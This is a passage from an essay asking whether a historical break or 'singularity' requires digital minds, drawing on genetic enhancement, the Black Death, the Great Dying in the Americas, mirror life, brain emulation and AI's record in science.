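Those who expect more from biology reply that a small group could transform science within one generation. If IQ followed the normal curve exactly, only about 2,400 people alive today would score above 175. A programme that raised 5,000 children with an average IQ of 175 would roughly double that number. If the average were 190, a level perhaps eight living people reach, the group would be almost unprecedented. One participant in *SRG 4* suggested that such people might solve problems nobody can solve now, including risks to human survival.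 Another answered that cleverer people might also have more dangerous ideas.

Some evidence supports the reply. *SRG 4* cites research which found that even among students in the top 1% for mathematical ability, those with higher scores did better in their later careers. But this research compared people within the present range, so it does not show how much an extra 30 points would add beyond it.

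Past gains in IQ scores provide evidence on the other side. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Nobody is sure how much of this was a real rise in intelligence and how much was familiarity with the kind of puzzles in the tests. But the total rise of perhaps 20 or 30 points brought no abrupt change, and economic growth in the leading countries did not speed up. Even if every family used embryo selection, a 7-point gain would equal only a little over two decades of that trend.

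A small rise in average intelligence can greatly increase the number of people at the top of the range. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145. That might speed up research noticeably, but the difficulty of finding new ideas would offset much of the benefit, and experiments would still take as long as before.

Ordinary embryo selection looks easy for a society to absorb, but repeated selection or chromosome selection might not be if either worked as well as its supporters hope. A few thousand people far beyond today's range of intelligence would meet Vinge's definition of a singularity. They could also make the future hard to predict, since a theory that no living physicist could have thought of might lead to technologies that nobody has planned for. But they would have to grow up first. A child born in 2027 will not turn 20 until 2047, and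 by then AI may have changed science more than these people could.

### Side effects, law and access

Selection for intelligence could also increase unwanted traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language account of the 2019 study, warns that higher IQ is genetically linked to a greater risk of autism and anorexia. The added risk would probably be small with a gain of 3 points, but it might not be after ten rounds of selection. Farmers have already caused serious health problems in dairy cows and chickens by breeding them for milk and meat. Doctors could not undo the enhancement if a child developed an unforeseen illness, and the child might pass the illness on.

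Unknown side effects therefore count most against the strong methods, which are the only ones likely to cause a break. Cautious scientists would make a small change, wait for the children to grow up, and then try a larger one. At 20 years per step, five steps would take a century.

In 2019, Karavani and colleagues reported that much of Europe allowed embryo testing only where there was a high risk of serious disease, that Israel and China did not permit it for traits, and that the United States had no such rule. Public support is also low. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose sharply afterwards, so these attitudes could change. National laws would do more to prevent widespread use than to stop a small programme, because a small programme needs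 only one willing government.

Unequal access would limit the effect on society and make society less fair. IVF is expensive, often unpleasant for the mother, and accounts for roughly 3% of American births. If all children born through IVF gained 7 IQ points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 10%, instead of quadrupling as it would if every child gained them. Existing polygenic scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, so the benefits would go mainly to families who already have advantages.

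Fukuyama's fear for equal rights is more serious for enhanced intelligence than for longer life. People already differ widely in intelligence and still have one vote each, which suggests that equal rights do not depend on equal ability. But bright children are now born in every social class, many to parents of ordinary intelligence, whereas an enhanced group could pass its advantage to its children and buy them further improvements. Within a few generations, the group might hold most of the senior posts in science, business and government without breaking any rule, and other people would have to rely on elections to keep it in check.

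## Can destruction alone count as a singularity?

If a plague or a war killed everyone, human affairs could not continue as before. Extinction therefore fits von Neumann's wording at least as well as runaway progress does, and it requires no new mind. A collapse that left survivors could also fit if their institutions did not last.

A society can undergo a break by growth, when it gains new abilities faster than its institutions can adjust, or by destruction, when it loses the people, equipment or knowledge those institutions depend on. Destruction is much easier to cause, because the loss of one essential input can stop a whole economy. If inputs had to be used in fixed proportions, making manufacturing free would raise a rich country's output by only about 11%, but losing half of all manufacturing would cut output in half. Substitutes would reduce the loss in practice, but destruction would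 still be easier because a weapon or a germ has to do only one thing well.

### The Black Death

The plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 spread across Europe within five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates from records for 274 places that the plague killed about 40% of the population. Other estimates go as high as 60%. The death rate varied widely even between neighbouring cities, with about 80% in Trento and 45% in Verona.

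Most of the good records come from a few regions, which may not have been typical. To find evidence elsewhere, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) studied pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less. Farmers grew less grain in southern Sweden, and forest spread over old fields in central Italy, but farmers in Poland grew more grain than before. The researchers concluded that the plague had devastated some regions and barely affected others, which casts doubt on the common claim that it killed half of Europe. Pollen may understate the deaths, though, because landless labourers could have taken over the fields of the dead.

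The plague killed people but left land, animals, tools and buildings intact, so each survivor had more of them. At first this did the survivors little good, because crops went unharvested and markets broke down. English real wages fell by about 20% in two years, but then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. In Florence, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. Spain had plenty of land and too few people even before the plague, and its wages and output per person fell for decades.

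Jedwab and colleagues discuss a formula for how much survivors gain. Let r be the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources. If the population falls from N₀ to N₁, and people and land can replace each other fairly easily, income per person is multiplied by

(1 − r + r·√(N₀/N₁))².

The table applies it to the loss of 40% of the population.

| Share of income from land and resources | Income per survivor | Total output |
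|---|---|---|
| 75% | up 48% | down 11% |
| 30%, as in poor countries today | up 18% | down 29% |
| 5%, roughly as in rich countries | up 3% | down 38% |

The formula leaves out the damage to trade and skills, which would be worse in an economy of specialists. Medieval Europe was unusually well placed to survive such a loss of population because most people farmed and land was a large part of its wealth. A modern country would gain much less from having more land per person.

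Landowners tried to keep the old order. England limited wages by law in 1349 and France in 1351, but employers who were short of workers soon had good reason to ignore the limits. In 1300, about half of England's people were serfs, tied to a lord's land. The share fell to about 35% by 1400, and only a few thousand serfs remained by 1500. But in Eastern Europe, lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, so the labour shortage alone did not determine whether serfdom ended.

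Many other institutions carried on. Oxford had about 1,190 students before the plague, 1,090 in the two decades around it and 1,550 by the end of the century. England and France paused their war in 1347 and were campaigning seriously again by 1355. By 1500, cities had on average regained their earlier populations. Most of Europe went through a terrible disaster and then a long adjustment, but the plague was a complete break for many Jews, because Christians blamed them for the disease and killed or expelled about half of Europe's Jewish communities.

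The same plague did more lasting damage in Egypt. Farms there depended on irrigation works that needed much the same upkeep however many people they fed. With too few workers to maintain them, the works decayed, fields flooded, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. The failing irrigation held back the rest of the economy, and real wages in Cairo fell for about a century even though labour was scarce.

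### The Americas after 1492

The epidemics and conquest that followed Columbus's arrival in the Americas come closest to a complete break caused by destruction. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived there in 1492. About 90% of that population was gone a century later. Europe had 70 to 88 million people in 1492, according to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019). Farmland covering an area about the size of France went out of use, and the forests that regrew there measurably reduced the carbon dioxide in the air.

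These figures are uncertain because nobody took a census before the epidemics. Estimates of Hispaniola's population alone run from 60,000 to 8 million. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 75% to 95% for the decline, which would be far worse than the Black Death even at the low end.

*Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, and that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. The smallpox epidemic struck during the Spanish invasion and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The Aztec and Inca states fell within a few decades of the Spaniards' arrival. Indigenous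 peoples, languages and many local customs survived, but under foreign rulers, laws and religion.

One reason for the difference from Europe is the share of people who died. Suppose only three people in a town know how to do an essential job. The chance that all three die is about 6% if each has a 40% chance of dying, and about 73% if each has a 90% chance. A society that loses nine tenths of its people can therefore lose much of its knowledge too, especially if it passes on skills by word of mouth.

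The other reason is conquest. After the Black Death, people mostly inherited from their own dead and lived under rulers they already knew, whereas in the Americas the conquerors took land, drove people from their homes and forced them to work. Collen and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over what caused the decline. Many scholars think that people died mainly because they had no resistance to the new diseases. Others put more weight on war, killing, famine, displacement and falling births, and treat disease as one cause among several. Local examples support each view. The causes also made one another worse, since people driven from their farms went hungry and were less able to survive an infection.

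The Inca case suggests that disease was not enough by itself to bring down a state. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the Spanish victory largely to disease, but its population figures, about 10 million Inca in 1532 and 8.3 million some twenty years later, are partly evidence against this. If those figures are even roughly right, the state fell while most of its people were still alive.

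For the peoples of Mexico and Peru, this was clearly a break in institutions, and hardly anyone there could have predicted it in 1490. Their most important decisions passed to outsiders, who were ordinary human beings without superior or copyable minds. Technology such as ships was only part of the cause, since smallpox was a natural disease. Still, if germs and soldiers could do this to whole societies, a technology that killed as many people could presumably do it too.

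### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

According to Bostrom, all historical collapses have been local, meaning that other advanced societies survived. New technologies could cause a global collapse. The survivors would then face no threat of conquest from outside, but they also couldn't get food or engineers from elsewhere.

He thought that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction. It might still do more damage to institutions than a plague with the same death toll, because it would destroy power stations, ports and records as well as people. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that took no part, though scientists disagree about how severe this would be.

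An engineered pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact, as the Black Death did, but could kill a much larger share of people. Bostrom noted that humanity might survive a disease that killed 95% of the population if some groups isolated themselves in time. Five per cent of today's population is about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 1300. The survivors would have libraries and spare machines, but few would know how to run a refinery or make antibiotics.

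Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. That may be right, but recovery could take a long time. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to regain its former size. If it grew only as fast as early farming populations, doubling every 900 years, it would take nearly 4,000 years, and the recovered world would share few institutions with ours.

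### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made such an organism, and the first would most plausibly be a bacterium.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other researchers warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might go undetected in people, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, as quoted in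 Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024).

The warning deserves to be taken seriously, partly because several of the scientists who gave it had themselves regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They published a 299-page technical report with their article. They estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would take major advances and a lot of money.

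There are also reasons for doubt. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to the news site KZ24, British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it avoid immune systems but also make ordinary cells harder for it to infect. Nobody has observed how a whole mirror organism behaves, and the only direct test would be to make one.

Most of the response has therefore focused on prevention. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, the synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates mirror life. RAND's reasoning, according to KZ24, is that regulators usually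 watch what happens with a technology and correct mistakes, which might be too late once a viable organism existed. Specialists in biology, security and regulation discussed mirror life at a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

### Runaway replicators

Early discussions of molecular manufacturing included a similar fear, called "grey goo", that tiny machines might escape and turn everything around them into copies of themselves. Drexler's early proposals encouraged the idea because he modelled his machines on living cells.

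Chris Phoenix and Drexler responded to the fear of runaway replicators in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, whose argument appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). They argued that manufacturing does not need free-standing machines that copy themselves. The tools inside a desktop factory do not need to move about, live off natural materials or mutate, and a tool removed from the factory would do nothing. Somebody could deliberately build a runaway replicator, but it would be very difficult and bring little reward, and they thought governments should ban such machines. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make and more attractive to investors.

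This argument answers the fear of an accident well, but it answers the fear of malice less completely, since some people have tried to cause mass death without expecting any profit. It also makes mirror bacteria look more dangerous than nanofactories, because bacteria already move, feed themselves, mutate and reproduce without instructions, which are the abilities that Phoenix and Drexler proposed to leave out of nanofactories.

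### Whether to count destruction

Some people, including Vinge, would reserve the word "singularity" for a kind of progress, which rules out destruction. Extinction also fits the prediction test poorly, because it would leave no human society to predict, and Bostrom observes that a future without people is easy to describe. Calling every catastrophe a singularity would make the word nearly useless, since even an asteroid impact might qualify.

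These are good reasons for using separate words, but they do not show that only new minds could break historical continuity. The Aztec and Inca states were destroyed, but not by a new kind of mind. The claim has to be restricted to breaks caused by growth, where Hanson's argument about scarce labour applies.

Whether a disaster counts as a singularity matters much less to people who plan against catastrophes, such as those deciding whether to fund a vaccine or a food reserve. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that ends intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential, whatever the cause. He discusses engineered viruses, nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent machines together because any of them might do this.

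The difference between growth and destruction still matters for policy, because a country would lose more by giving up some technologies than others. A country that gave up advanced AI or molecular manufacturing would lose large benefits and might fall behind its rivals. It would lose much less by refusing to create mirror bacteria, since chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for medicines, and those molecules cannot reproduce.

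## Would other technologies lead to digital minds, or depend on them?

Although a germ can destroy a society without any other invention, the technologies that might speed up growth are unlikely to develop separately. If nanotechnology led to advanced AI within a few years, or AI to nanotechnology, people could reasonably disagree about which had caused the singularity that followed, partly because they might mean different things by "cause".

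Vinge wrote in 1993 that small things trigger even the largest avalanche. He was arguing that people could still influence how a singularity began, but an avalanche also illustrates three kinds of cause:

- The trigger sets off the change. A skier might trigger an avalanche.
- The engine keeps the change accelerating. Moving snow knocks more snow loose.
- The enabling conditions must already exist. An avalanche needs a steep slope and plenty of snow.

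The claim that a singularity requires digital minds is about what drives it or makes it possible, while the claim that digital minds will trigger one is a prediction about what sets it off. Either claim could be true without the other. An avalanche requires snow, for example, but either a skier or a falling rock could set it off. Vinge thought the trigger for a singularity might be trivial, such as researchers changing a few settings on a program that had never worked before.

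### Which would come first?

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom called it an open question whether nanotechnology or superintelligence would come first, but he believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other. He expected design work to hold back nanotechnology, and a superintelligence could do that work quickly. Nanotechnology would supply computers more powerful than a human brain, and he guessed that programmers might then need only a few years to develop the software for superintelligence.

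If software for artificial minds proved too difficult to write, people could use nanotechnology to scan outstanding brains and run them as uploads. Bostrom set this out in September 1998 as the "nanotech-uploading argument". Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. An upload that ran a million times faster than a person would experience about 2,700 years in a day. Bostrom thought the uploads would almost certainly design better computers in that time and could build them at once, because they would control a laboratory that worked at molecular speed. He concluded that a singularity would come no later than uploading.

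In this argument, nanotechnology starts the process and helps make it possible, while digital minds drive it. The claim that this could all happen within 24 hours depends on the molecular laboratory, because without it the uploads would spend most of their 2,700 years waiting for people to carry out experiments.

Computers have since become powerful enough without nanotechnology. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated the human brain's processing power at 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer can do more than 4 × 10^17, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. A simulation that models the shape and electrical behaviour of every neuron could need far more, about 2 × 10^19 according to Bostrom's 2005 postscript.

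Bostrom also expected programmers to learn from neuroscience, because he thought backpropagation, then the usual way to train artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable values. AI has reached its present level without molecular manufacturing and with only loose inspiration from the brain, so nanotechnology is a much less likely route to AI than it seemed in 1998.

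Biology has weaker links to digital minds. In a later, annotated version of his essay, Vinge added that even the biological route to a singularity depended on better computer hardware, "although in an indirect way". He did not explain how, but geneticists do rely on computers.

Enhancing people therefore depends on computer hardware, as it does on electricity and laboratory glassware, but not on digital minds, because a computer that adds up genetic scores isn't doing a scientist's job. If "requires" covered every tool, nearly every modern technology would require computers, and we would learn very little from the claim.

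The link in the other direction is stronger, because enhanced people might build better AI. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to improve human intelligence first, so that more competent people would build it. Biology would then enable, and perhaps trigger, an acceleration driven by machines. But children enhanced before birth would take decades to become researchers, and AI developers show little sign of waiting that long.

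### How close is brain emulation?

Biology or nanotechnology could lead most directly to digital minds through brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match what a brain does. An emulation must also reproduce how the brain works internally, at some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

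Emulating a brain requires a map of how its neurons connect, called a connectome. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete one, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took about a decade to make. Researchers sliced the tissue into extremely thin sections and photographed each one with an electron microscope. AI programs traced the neurons from one image to the next, and people then spent years checking the results.

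The table shows how far researchers have got with five species.

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | What models can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten worms | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Some eye movements, swimming to follow a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All | Parts of feeding and grooming |
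| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2%, mostly unchecked | Activity in parts of the brain, using partly inferred connections |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth, mostly unchecked | Tests of computing capacity, using guessed connections |

The fly results are the most impressive. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model in which researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a digital fly brain and let the activity spread through the mapped connections. The resulting pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

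The start-up Eon has since claimed the first full emulation of a fly's brain in a simulated body, and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from the 2024 work and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body, so outsiders could not check it.

Hobbyists have also connected the new map to video games. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* describes how a programmer fed images from the shooting game Doom into the fly's visual neurons and translated the resulting activity into moves and shots. But the programmer chose which neurons would control which moves, so this was not a digital fly playing the game. A map of connections also leaves out many of the cells' electrical properties and the chemistry between them.

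The roundworm shows how much a map of neural connections can leave out. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, yet a leading model from 2024 includes only 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and reproduces one kind of movement. Another group, which had recordings from 284 worms, found that it would need recordings from about 8,400 to predict the worm's brain activity over 180 time steps instead of 20.

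Recording is the hardest part to scale up. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see every signal. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or just over 1%. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold in 25 years. At that rate, researchers would be able to record a whole mouse brain in about 23 years and a human one in about 60, though physical limits may prevent either. Researchers hope instead to learn from small animals how to work out what a neuron does from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

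Mapping has become much cheaper, largely because of AI. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing 200–300 million dollars and checking the results by hand another 7–21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay and helped write the 2025 report, now thinks it would take about five years and cost 100 million dollars. He credits a method of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show its details, coloured labels that distinguish neighbouring neurons, and a better AI program for tracing neurons. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about 120 billion dollars.

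Computing capacity is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a fairly simple model of a mouse brain takes up 15–30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a model of a human brain would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips available in 2025, and large AI companies own many more than that. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of the speed of a real brain. But they guessed the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and included only about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

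Schons thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, though he considered emulation absurd when he first heard people discuss it seriously in 2023. He knows the field well, but he also hopes to recruit more people to it, and fewer than 500 worldwide now work directly on emulation. The falling cost of mapping brains supports his forecast. One reason for doubt is that researchers have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for 40 years and still can't reproduce most of the worm's behavior.

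Emulation therefore looks unlikely to produce digital minds before AI does. It already depends on AI to trace neurons, though a program that can only trace neurons is not a digital mind. Nanotechnology could help if it let researchers read the molecules at every connection between neurons, but they would then have to work out what those molecules did.

### What AI has done for other sciences

AI has made its clearest contribution to biology by predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding one by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in an international contest about as accurately as experiments could. The contest used unpublished structures, so the test was fair. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later found serious errors in some of the predictions that AlphaFold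 had rated most reliable. They concluded that its predictions were valuable hypotheses but did not replace experiments.

Claims about new materials have held up less well. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them probably stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

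In the same week, a team in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory run by AI had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues analysed the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. The laboratory had misidentified most of the products, and the rest were already known. The robots had worked fast, but the software was poor at identifying what they had made.

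Drugs take longer to check. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of a lung drug for which AI had helped to choose the biological target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, and Insilico ran it.

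In all these examples, AI sped up one stage of research, and people still had to do or check much of the rest. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that much more capable AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He described future systems that would be cleverer than Nobel prize-winners in most fields and run as millions of copies. They would plan experiments and direct laboratories, as well as analyse data.

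Amodei, whose company sells AI, is forecasting roughly a tenfold speed-up, and no field of biology has yet sped up that much. Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are trials, making everything else instantaneous would not even double the pace. Amodei answers that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit. Companies tested the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year because the vaccines worked so well. That is a good answer for infections, but testing a treatment for ageing would still take years.

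If Amodei is right, medicine might end ageing and upset pension systems within a decade or two. The treatment would trigger that disruption, but digital minds would have made it possible by doing the research.

### Nanotechnology first, AI five years later

Imagine that AI stalls at about its present level, and that in 2040 a company starts selling a desktop factory that can build copies of itself. World output grows by 15% a year and doubles by 2045. The factories also make computers extremely cheap, so developers can train far larger models than before. In 2045 one of these models can do nearly all human work, and output then doubles every year, growing 32-fold by 2050.

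If institutions cope until 2045 and then fail, the factory is the trigger of the singularity and digital minds are its engine. Without the new model, cheap factories would have kept raising output for a while, but growth would have slowed as human work became the bottleneck. In this version, a singularity still requires digital minds, but they don't have to come first. The earlier decades of AI research are an enabling condition, since cheap computers would achieve little if nobody knew how to train a model.

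But institutions might fail before the new model arrives in 2045. In 2042, for example, countries that depend on exporting manufactured goods could become unable to pay their police and teachers, and armed groups with self-copying weapons factories could overthrow several governments. The new model could not have caused this, so the break in institutions would not have required artificial minds, although the explosive growth that followed still might.

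### A world that stops AI research

If every government banned the training of new AI models in 2030 and the ban lasted 50 years, biologists would carry on with the computers and programs they already had. Vinge would doubt the premise, because he thought forbidding advances in automation merely ensured that somebody else would get them first.

Without better AI, biology would advance at roughly its usual pace. If Amodei is right about how much AI could speed up biology, researchers without it might need until 2080 to make discoveries that advanced AI could have made in five years. Genetically enhanced children born in the 2030s would begin their careers in the 2050s, and any singularity they caused would probably take generations.

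The ban would not cover brain emulation, because mapping a brain and running it on a computer doesn't involve training an AI model. Fifty years is enough time for Schons's forecast to come true, even if progress is slower without better tracing programs. If neuroscientists succeeded, employers could copy the emulations as easily as any other software, and growth might explode as Hanson described. A singularity that began with brain research in this way would disprove the claim that AI is necessary, but not the claim that digital minds are.

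Even if governments closed the loophole by banning emulation too, somebody could release an engineered virus in 2060 that killed most people in every country. Few institutions would survive, and making and spreading the virus would not have required a digital mind.
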